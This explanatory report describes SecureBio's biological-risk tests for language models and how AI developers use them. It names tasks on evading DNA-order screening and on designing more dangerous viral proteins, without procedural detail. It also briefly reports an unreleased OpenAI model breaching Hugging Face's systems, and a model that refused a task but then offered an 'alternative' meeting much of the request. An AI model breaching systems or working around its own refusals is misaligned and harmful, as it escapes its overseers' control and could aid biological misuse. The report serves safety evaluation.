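# SecureBio's influence on AI developers' biological risk assessments and safeguards

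## Who is SecureBio, and how do AI developers judge biological risk?

SecureBio is a nonprofit biosecurity research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics. Its AI team writes tests that measure large language models' knowledge of biology and their ability to use it. These models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the team examines some of them before their developers release them. The concern is that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen when they would otherwise have failed, or help an expert design a worse one. SecureBio also helps developers reduce the risks identified, according to *AI and Biotechnology Risks*, a page on its website.

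The team tripled its headcount in 2025, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the year by SecureBio's executive director and its director of AI. Its flagship test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which uses text and images to test practical troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Mueller and Donoughe report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their risk frameworks or model cards. A model card, also called a system card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A citation in either kind of document is weak evidence of influence, because a developer can publish a score that its safety staff never relied on, and even a score they did rely on may not have changed the decision.

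### From test result to decision

Each developer writes its own policy for these decisions. Anthropic's post on its safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains the principle as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as biological skill that could help someone build a weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. That level is called a capability threshold.

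The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on severe risks, describes how OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a risk threshold. Before a release, staff run automated tests. For each test, they set in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve probing by experts, laboratory studies or an assessment by an outside organization.

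For a model over the threshold, a second report covers the ways someone could use it to do severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The panel then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, with oversight from a board committee. For major releases, the company has committed to publishing the scope and results of its tests and its reasoning, with redactions where it thinks safety or intellectual property requires them.

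An organization like SecureBio has no vote in this process. OpenAI promises outside testing of capabilities only when it judges that a release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". If the panel asks outside biologists for their opinions, those opinions form one part of the evidence. A high test score does not trigger safeguards by itself, because the panel also considers how sound the test was. It is even harder to tell whether a SecureBio test led to a safeguard because OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. A safeguard that appears after a SecureBio test may have been in development for months.

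### The thresholds

OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model is rated High if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. OpenAI commits to holding back a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

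OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that US health authorities rank as most dangerous. A model is also Critical if, when connected to the right tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. At this level, OpenAI's commitment covers development as well as release, and it says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

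Those definitions date from April 2025. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework that contains them. It was doing so because an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, was close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. The existing framework stayed in use during the rewrite, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, designated Astra under it as the company's first Critical model, on cybersecurity grounds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a newer routine, with one safety review before a model moves from research to use inside the company and another before it reaches the public. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee remain, although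 the wording is that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

Anthropic's best-known label, ASL-3, works differently because it names a set of protections, not a level of ability. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds who tried to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

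In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Those protections include access controls, security controls, and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges.

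The thresholds are now called CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known weapons. According to the third-party summary of the policy in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. This is close to OpenAI's High threshold. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and its wording changed in May 2026. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, reports that the earlier text referred to assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The later text requires that the model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face the new wording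 sets a higher bar, since a model can assist a team of experts long before it can replace the best of them. Version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and includes rules for external review of the company's risk reports.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. Each marks a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds mitigations. In 2025, the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerned help to people of limited means who want to cause mass harm, so all three companies worry first about amateurs with known weapons.

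None of these thresholds is defined by a test score, and a developer can act without being sure that a model has reached one. Anthropic described its ASL-3 decision as precautionary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced the company's first High classification in similar terms, acknowledging that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm. Under a precautionary rule, a test result can affect the decision without proving that a model is dangerous, as long as it removes a reason to think the model is safe.

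### Four kinds of evidence

The most common test is a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method. The questions may be multiple-choice or ask for free text that a grader marks against a rubric. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the biological evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% of those in OpenAI's and 80% of those in Google DeepMind's. It also found that the VCT was one of the three most common public sets. Benchmarks are popular because anyone with the questions can rerun them on the next model and compare the scores. However, a model with web access may look up the answers. OpenAI calls this contamination, because the score rises although the model has not shown the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure.

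In an agentic evaluation, the model works through a task in several steps with tools such as code and web search, and the tester scores the result. SecureBio's main example is ABC-Bench, which covers some of the practical tasks involved in assembling the DNA of a virus. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared models on ABC-Bench with biologists who had PhDs, at least a year of molecular biology experience and two years of coding experience. The models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures but performed less consistently on tasks that required biological creativity. This kind of test is closer than a quiz to what a malicious user would need, but it still covers separate parts of a long process.

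In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model without a script to see whether it has dangerous knowledge or will assist with harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes these exercises as dynamic and adversarial, often with a simulated attack. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had experts from Signature Science, a national-security contractor, design scenarios to test whether the model could help create a novel biological threat. The experts rated none of the conversations as Critical. The model could synthesize published literature on modifying pathogens, but it gave no significant help in designing new threats beyond what existing resources offer. Unlike a fixed question set, red-teaming lets experts follow up on surprising answers. But different experts ask different questions, so the results are hard to compare across models.

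Uplift trials measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet, so they need a control group. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefense experts then graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially those with Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors.

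Writing a good plan doesn't show that someone can carry it out, and there is less evidence from real laboratories. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, eight participants carried out basic laboratory protocols with or without Claude. Anthropic found no uplift. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which counts against the common argument that the need for hands-on skill will keep amateurs out. The pilot was too small and its protocols too basic to settle the question, and Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum.

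Uplift trials match the thresholds most closely, since High and CB-1 are both about what a person could do with the model's help. But these trials are slow and need many participants, while a benchmark can be run on every new version. SecureBio has assessed OpenAI's models using benchmarks, agentic tasks and red-teaming, which provide only indirect evidence of uplift.

### Refusals, filters and helpful-only models

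Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, which makes all of this testing harder. If a model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could answer it correctly. In an extreme case, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers work with especially dangerous viruses. On the questions it did answer, it scored higher than the version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that SecureBio was testing in April 2026, which refused almost none. The comparison means little, because the Opus score is based on less than a tenth of the test, and quite possibly on the less dangerous questions.

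A refusal in this sense is learned behavior, whereas a system-level filter is separate software that blocks hazardous requests or answers regardless of how the model would respond. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers that act as such filters, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs in real time and blocking a narrow class of harmful information. SecureBio records refusals and filter blocks separately in its agentic tests because a developer can switch off a filter for a tester but can't switch off the model's training in the same way.

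To measure what a model can do, developers make a helpful-only version (SecureBio also calls it "railfree") that lacks learned refusals. OpenAI's framework requires capability tests to use a version with a negligible refusal rate, since someone determined to misuse the model might find a way around the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because better prompts or tools may bring out more capability.

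Outside testers do not always get such a version. For the GPT-5.5 assessment, OpenAI turned off the filters on biological content, but the model still refused many of the tasks in ABLE, SecureBio's test of work with protein-design software, and SecureBio could conclude little from the few runs that remained. In one task, the model refused in every run but often then offered an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request.

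Testing whether the public is safe from a model requires keeping its refusals and filters in place. Assessments that use a helpful-only model, or turn off the filters as the GPT-5.5 assessment did, can show what a model can do but not how often the released product would block a dangerous request.

### SecureBio's work before the system cards

SecureBio began working on language models in 2023 with colleagues at MIT. That year, Soice and colleagues published *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Gopal and colleagues followed with *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and retrain it. Benjamin Mueller, now SecureBio's executive director, co-wrote the second paper, as did Kevin Esvelt, the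 MIT professor whose research group is affiliated with SecureBio.

Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) set out their policy conclusions in *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities*, a letter of February 2, 2024, to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They said that rapid progress in AI over the past year had led SecureBio to expand its technical team to study misuse. They asked for every new frontier model to be tested before release, both with its safety features and after fine-tuning had removed them. If a model crossed a threshold only without its safety features, the authorities might restrict open release of its weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove those features. This applies the reasoning behind helpful-only testing to open models.

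The letter also reads like a plan for what SecureBio later built. It proposed multiple-choice benchmarks on virology topics, open questions that a second AI model would grade, and practical tasks such as reconstructing viral genomes or modifying a pathogen's genes without alerting the companies that screen DNA orders. ABC-Bench now includes tasks on designing viral DNA fragments and on evading that screening. Esvelt and colleagues wrote that models at the time did "not seem to significantly increase biological risk", based on studies by OpenAI and by RAND, a policy research institute.

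SecureBio also contributed to the 2024 WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. SecureBio lists the paper among its publications, with Anjali Gopal as third author. The paper, subtitled *Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning*, pairs the test with a remedy, unlearning, which alters a model after training so that it loses particular knowledge.

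Others were already testing models for developers by then. In the studies by RAND and OpenAI, teams of varying skill planned a hypothetical biological attack with either an AI model or only the internet. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, wrote many of OpenAI's test questions. OpenAI and Gryphon designed a set of long-form questions covering a biological attack from idea to release, and a multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge, which people learn through lab work and seldom write down.

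SecureBio's questions were among these by July 2025. The system card for ChatGPT agent reports results on 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, which OpenAI ran itself, and separately describes an assessment by SecureBio's staff. Two of the card's seven lines of biological and chemical evidence relied on SecureBio's work.

### Four routes of influence

Those two entries correspond to different ways SecureBio can affect a developer's decision. One is through a licensed test, for which SecureBio supplies the questions and the developer runs them and interprets the score. Mueller and Donoughe say that SecureBio now licenses its evaluations to several leading developers. The test can inform decisions that SecureBio's staff don't know about.

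In an outside assessment, SecureBio's staff work with an unreleased model and write up what they find. In April 2026, they had a week with two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 (versions saved during its development). This route lets SecureBio notice things nobody thought to ask about, but it is also the one where SecureBio depends most on the developer for time and access.

SecureBio's advice is harder to trace. SecureBio has checked the quality of developers' own tests and recruited experts to provide human scores for comparison. It has also briefed US national security officials and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so some of its influence on developers may come through the government.

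Last, SecureBio supplies material for the safeguards themselves. It has given developers training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering training data. Mueller and Donoughe say this material directly informed the design of several frontier models, which they do not name. SecureBio has also written BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. Such material can affect a model without a threshold decision, because a developer that removes a topic from the training data changes the model before anyone tests it.

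## What do SecureBio's tests measure?

SecureBio uses seven tests to measure what a model can do in biology. Four are static benchmarks with questions on virology, molecular biology and rare specialist knowledge. The other three are agentic evaluations, in which the model has to design DNA or proteins, program a laboratory robot or rebuild a piece of biological software. The VCT is the best known of the seven, and SecureBio modelled two of the others on it.

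### How SecureBio built the VCT

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure whether a model can give the help that researchers usually get from colleagues when a virology experiment fails. Researchers turn to colleagues because much of what virologists know about their methods is unwritten. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the model must work out what went wrong or what to do next.

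In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a virologist on the project describes how the team wrote the test. The team recruited virologists, many of them at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Each needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Sixty-eight of them submitted more than 500 questions from their own lab work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither side knew who the other was. People without the expertise then tried to answer the questions using web searches, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

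SecureBio also wrote an FAQ for contributors to what appears to be the same project. SecureBio paid them by the question and barred them from drafting with language models, partly to keep the material out of training data. In the FAQ, it named government agencies and nongovernmental organizations as the main audience and promised to keep the questions away from AI developers. By July 2025 OpenAI was running SecureBio's virology questions itself, so SecureBio must have relaxed that promise for at least some of its material.

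The test covers dual-use virology methods, which can serve both legitimate research and misuse, and some closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. Every technique in the test is a standard one that researchers use daily for beneficial work, and SecureBio says that the VCT does not measure hazardousness as such. A high score therefore shows that a model is good at troubleshooting virology experiments in general, but not that it would be as good with the most dangerous viruses.

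### All correct or nothing

SecureBio can run the VCT with free-text answers or as a list of statements from which the model picks the correct ones. In the list format, the model gets credit only if it selects exactly the correct statements, so guessing rarely works. For example, if a question has five statements and at least one is correct, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible answers, and a blind guess succeeds about 3.2% of the time. The chance is 6.7% with four statements and 0.1% with ten. On an ordinary multiple-choice question with five options and one right answer, a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time.

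The rule also gives low scores to people with partial knowledge. Suppose again that every question has five statements, and that someone judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the rest. Their expected score is then *p*⁵. A person who is right about 74% of the statements would score only 22%, and one who is right about 85% would score 44%. These figures are rough, because real statements within a question are not independent, but they show how one test-taker can double another's score while knowing only moderately more. A score of 50% on the VCT means something quite different from 50% on a school exam, so it makes sense to compare VCT scores with experts' scores under the same rule.

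### The expert baseline and the scores since 2025

Few virologists know all of the field's methods, so SecureBio asked each expert which areas they knew best and gave them questions from those areas only. The experts could use the internet but still averaged 22.1%.

SecureBio compared these results with those of the leading models of early 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio ranks a model against the experts by comparing it with each expert on the questions that expert answered. By that measure, o3 beat 94% of the virologists within their own specialties. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and ranked in the 81st percentile, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and ranked in the 75th. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published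 the test.

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025), a separate comparison of 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, reports similar results. Over that period, the top score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold. On those questions, o3 did about twice as well as the experts.

The experts may have done so badly on questions in their own fields partly because SecureBio removed the questions that an outsider could answer by searching. The answer key also lowered their scores, because the correct answer to a VCT question is the one that a few virologists agreed on, and an expert with a different but workable method gets no credit for it. SecureBio thinks that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the consensus, while models have learned it from papers, forums and patents. That is a plausible account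 of what the VCT rewards, and it means that a virologist who scores 22% may still be very good in the lab.

The same answer key becomes a problem as models improve. SecureBio found that models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers on a few questions, and it acknowledged that expert knowledge may stop being a reliable standard. If some of the key is wrong, a perfect model would score below 100% by an unknown amount.

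By April 2026, a checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to do so. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the summer of 2026, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 54% without Codex, OpenAI's software for running its models as coding agents. The top score rose by about ten percentage points in a little over a year. The best models still get almost half the questions wrong, but their ranking against experts can't show further improvement because they have already reached the 100th percentile.

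### Why the figures differ between documents

Several developers' documents give different numbers of questions and different human baselines for the VCT. OpenAI describes its set as 350 unpublished questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which covers an open-weight model, describes a VCT of 279 questions.

| Document | Questions | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, 2025 | 322, of which 101 are text-only | 22.1% |
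| OpenAI's system card, July 2025 | 350 held-out questions | 40% |
| OpenAI's system card, April 2026 | 350 held-out questions | 22.1% |
| Reflection AI, November 2026 | 279, of which it used 107 without images | 21.1% on text-only questions |

OpenAI's set is larger, so it must contain questions from outside the 322. Some may come from the 500 or more that experts originally submitted, but this is a guess. SecureBio does have a known reason to keep separate sets. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), its published principles for testing include holding some questions back. They also include planting canary strings, distinctive pieces of text used to detect whether a model has trained on a leaked test.

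The change in OpenAI's baseline matters more than the number of questions. A model that scores 44% is barely ahead of the experts if they score 40%, but scores twice as high as they do if they score 22%. OpenAI gives no reason for the change. The 40% could come from a different group of experts, an easier set of questions or a more lenient scoring rule. OpenAI probably took the later figure of 22.1% from SecureBio, which published exactly that average in 2025. But SecureBio's experts answered questions from the set of 322, in their own specialties, and it is unclear how well their average applies to a set of 350.

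Reflection AI excluded the 172 questions with images, leaving 107. SecureBio counted only 101 text-only questions in 2025, so Reflection AI's version can't just be the original test with 43 questions missing. SecureBio may have added questions, or rewritten some to no longer need a picture. The two expert averages are close, at 21.1% and 22.1%, which suggests that the text-only questions are about as hard for people as the full set.

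Even on identical questions, scores can differ depending on how refusals are counted. SecureBio often gives a refusal-corrected score, which ignores the questions a model declined to answer, but refusals can also be counted as wrong answers. A model that refuses 35% of a test and answers 70% of the rest correctly would score 70% by the first method and 45.5% by the second. Both scores are correct, but a developer will mislead readers if it compares its own score by one method with a competitor's score by the other.

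Scores also depend on the version of the model and the software around it. In April 2026, SecureBio scored the GPT-5.5 checkpoint at 53.2% on its World-Class Biology test. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol put the new model at 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. The six-point gap between the two GPT-5.5 scores may reflect a later version of the model or a different setup. That gap is more than half the total rise in VCT scores since o3, so small differences between scores from different documents deserve little weight.

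### The other question-and-answer tests

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) comes closer to the material that the VCT leaves out. Its questions concern practical work with viruses that a panel of experts identified as being of especially high concern for misuse, including certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. They cover isolating viruses, altering their genes, growing them in tissue culture and troubleshooting experiments. The test is text-only and follows the VCT's design. Mueller and Donoughe list it among SecureBio's non-public benchmarks. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 64.7% on the HPCT and 52.0% on the VCT, but the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so it did not necessarily know more about dangerous viruses than about virology in general.

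The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers the ordinary techniques that the VCT excludes. A panel again chose the topics, which are methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, such as getting DNA into bacteria, cutting it with enzymes and detecting proteins with a western blot. The test again uses the VCT's format without images, and it is not public. Very little of this knowledge is dangerous in itself, but it is relevant to biosecurity because someone who can't do the routine steps will not get as far as the hazardous ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 60% without Codex.

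World-Class Biology, also non-public, consists of 96 questions that only a handful of specialists in the world can answer, covering experimental design, specialized biological mechanisms and inferences from one species to another. The model answers in its own words, and a rubric lists what the answer must and must not contain. The exclusions penalize a model that mentions everything it can think of in the hope of including the right answer. This test is more relevant than the VCT to OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2, which concern help for experts with novel threats. However, some of its human baseline rests on few answers. SecureBio notes that GPT-5.5 beat every specialist except one, who had answered only two questions.

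### The agentic tests

ABC-Bench (Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark) has three tasks, which system cards often list under their separate names. In Fragment Design, the model designs short pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. In Screening Evasion, it has to get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join DNA fragments. The model can run code and use biology software in all three tasks, and can also search the web in the second and third. A program scores each submission from 0 to 1. The paper is public, but anyone who wants to use the benchmark has to contact SecureBio.

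*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) also collected 175 hours of work from human experts, who had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. They averaged 0.33 on Fragment Design, 0.22 on Screening Evasion and 0.20 on the robot task. Every model in the study beat the median expert on all three. Some of that advantage came from coding rather than biology. All three tasks involve programming in Python, and SecureBio says the experts fell behind most consistently on coding, even though its staff corrected simple syntax errors before scoring. SecureBio considers Screening Evasion a more informative task for biosecurity because it depends most on biological creativity.

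For the robot task, SecureBio also checked whether success in simulation carried over to a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the programs from a kit's instructions, webcam photographs of the robot and a person's description of where the materials were. The person loaded each program and passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts produced the correct DNA, which Liu and colleagues confirmed by sequencing. The model succeeded more often than in simulation, probably because it didn't always check its own work there, whereas in the laboratory it received every error message until the program ran. The experiment used a standard commercial kit and the manufacturer's test DNA, so it is evidence about automation and not about work with a pathogen.

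ABLE, the Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation, tests whether a language model can operate specialized biological AI models (BAIMs), such as AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and ProteinMPNN, which proposes new protein sequences. The goal is to design a variant of a viral protein that has more dangerous properties but still folds correctly. In one task, the model plans the whole project, and a second AI model grades the plan against a rubric. Eight other tasks cover individual steps, such as finding the protein's structure, choosing a design tool and ranking the finished designs. A program scores each of these eight tasks from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The method is public, but SecureBio has withheld the name of the virus, the properties in question and the scoring details.

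At each step of ABLE, the model receives any correct results it needs from earlier steps, so one early mistake doesn't ruin the rest. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) suggests estimating the chance of completing the whole workflow by multiplying the rates of perfect scores on the eight steps. Gemini 3 Pro was the only one of 15 models with at least one perfect score on every step. Its rates were 100% on four steps and 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% on the others, which multiply to 2.7%, or about one complete success in 37 attempts. The model might do worse if it had to work from its own earlier mistakes. A user who checked the intermediate results and retried the failures would do better, so the figure doesn't predict what a person could achieve with the model's help.

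Eleven specialists in protein design or structural biology attempted three of ABLE's tasks, with one to four hours for each. They averaged 0.86 when they ran the design tool themselves, and no model clearly beat that score. On the planning task they averaged 0.55, while Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 0.88. The planning scores measure only how complete the plan was, and a model can write a long, thorough plan much faster than a person with only an hour. Cai and colleagues also found that seven of the 15 models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every task.

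ReproBAIT is the newest of the seven. An agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it, and the score is the share of the original tool's reported performance that the rebuilt version achieves. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% on average and matched or slightly exceeded every other model in the comparison. Scientists who consider a biological tool too risky to release may still publish a paper about it, and keeping the software private offers less protection if an agent can rebuild the tool from the paper. SecureBio's published summary of the result doesn't name the tools or specify who can use the test.

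### The dashboard and the Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio now publishes its scores on a dashboard called Trends in Biology, which covers models from nine companies over more than three years. Its staff test every model with the same procedure and settings, which removes many of the discrepancies between developers' own documents. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025) records an early grant of $18,550 to the project to support more transparency about how models perform in biology.

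The dashboard also combines results from several tests into one number, the Bio Capabilities Index. It uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index of model ability, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This puts models on one scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests. The index is useful for following a trend over several years but less useful for a decision about a particular model, because two models with the same number may have different strengths, one in troubleshooting and the other in writing code for robots.

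Refusals lower the index as well. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, which argues for government-backed testing of biological capabilities, reports that some newer models rank below older ones from the same family because their developers added safeguards. The overall trend is still upward, but a lower score for a new model may only mean that it refuses more questions.

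## How much do the scores say about real danger?

A low score on a test like the VCT can reassure a developer, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A novice who tries to produce a virus will run into failed experiments, so a model that can't troubleshoot virology is unlikely to help them much. But a model that troubleshoots well on a written test may still be of little use to someone with no lab experience. Epoch AI similarly says of biological benchmarks in general that a poor result is a good sign that the model adds little risk, while a good result is "highly ambiguous".

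A low score can be stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could give a novice dangerous help, and that 95% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones would beat the experts on the test. If the new model falls short of the experts, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1%. If it beats them, the chance rises only to about 17%. Now suppose that 95% of harmless models would beat the experts too. The developer's estimate then stays at 10% whatever the score, because dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to beat the experts.

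A high score can still affect a decision by removing a reason to think a model is safe, as in Anthropic's precautionary ASL-3 decision. Luca Righetti (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes that until recently companies could point to models doing worse than experts to help rule out risks. Most of the benchmarks can no longer be used this way, and he considers them insufficient by themselves. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that VCT results have influenced developers' recent decisions to add safeguards. It doesn't say which decisions, but the scores most likely mattered by removing a reason to think the models were safe.

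### When every model beats the experts

Researchers call a test saturated when they can no longer learn much from it about new models, but they disagree about when that happens. Anthropic described the VCT as saturated in its Claude 4 system card because the model had passed the expert baseline. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Both have a point, because the test could still rank models but could no longer provide the reassurance of a score below the experts'.

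Once all the leading models outscore the experts, a developer can't use the experts' score to distinguish its new release from the last one. It can still compare the models' raw scores, but nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at any particular score. Harder tests help only for a while, since the agents that Liu and colleagues tested had already outscored the median expert on ABC-Bench.

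SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) found that the model was highly capable across SecureBio's benchmarks. Some scores were higher than earlier models' and some were lower, with no distinct jump, so they gave OpenAI little new reason to treat this release differently from the previous one. SecureBio called a problem with the model's refusals its most consequential finding.

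Saturation within months also removes most of a benchmark's value if that value was mainly in showing that models were worse than experts. Righetti estimates that the VCT cost about $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions from the research organization FutureHouse, cost about $2.9 million.

### What Epoch AI found in developers' documents

Epoch AI published its review in June 2025, before OpenAI's first High classification. Anson Ho and Arden Berg examined what eight developers had published about their biological testing. They counted ten evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found nothing published on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had evaluated their models for biological risk.

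The reviewers considered the VCT much more informative than the other two common public benchmarks, LAB-Bench and WMDP. WMDP mostly tests textbook knowledge. Part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors deliberately added to published protocols, but an attacker could use the correct version. The VCT at least tests the practical knowledge that someone working with animal viruses would need. Three SecureBio researchers gave feedback on the review, so this praise isn't wholly independent, but readers can check the reasons against the tests.

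The rest of the evidence was hard for outsiders to judge. Only Anthropic had stated which result on a particular test would indicate serious risk, and one of its thresholds made little sense as published. In the trial where participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, the internet-only group scored 25%, and the threshold appeared to be five times that, or 125%. Anthropic hadn't said whether scores could go above 100%. Disclosing the range of the scoring scale would pose little danger, though some secrecy is reasonable when the subject is weapons.

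Ho and Berg also found that the tests did little to answer the arguments of those most skeptical of the risk, who say that making a pathogen takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed, and physical skills that nobody learns from text. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but judged Anthropic's precautions largely justified because the evaluations hadn't ruled out the danger either. They thought developers would probably need trials with people in laboratories to learn more.

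### Novices at a computer

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the early planning studies by OpenAI and RAND found no statistically significant uplift. In OpenAI's study of 100 participants, GPT-4 helped at most slightly.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with 2025 models. The study came from the company Scale AI, but seven of its 19 authors were SecureBio researchers, and at least five of its eight sets of tasks were SecureBio's own tests. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several leading models. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, each under only one of the two conditions.

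On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, AI raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, experts scored higher than novices with AI, 32.5% to 25.3%. AI made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where participants without it scored slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which probably removed much of the work a model could have helped with.

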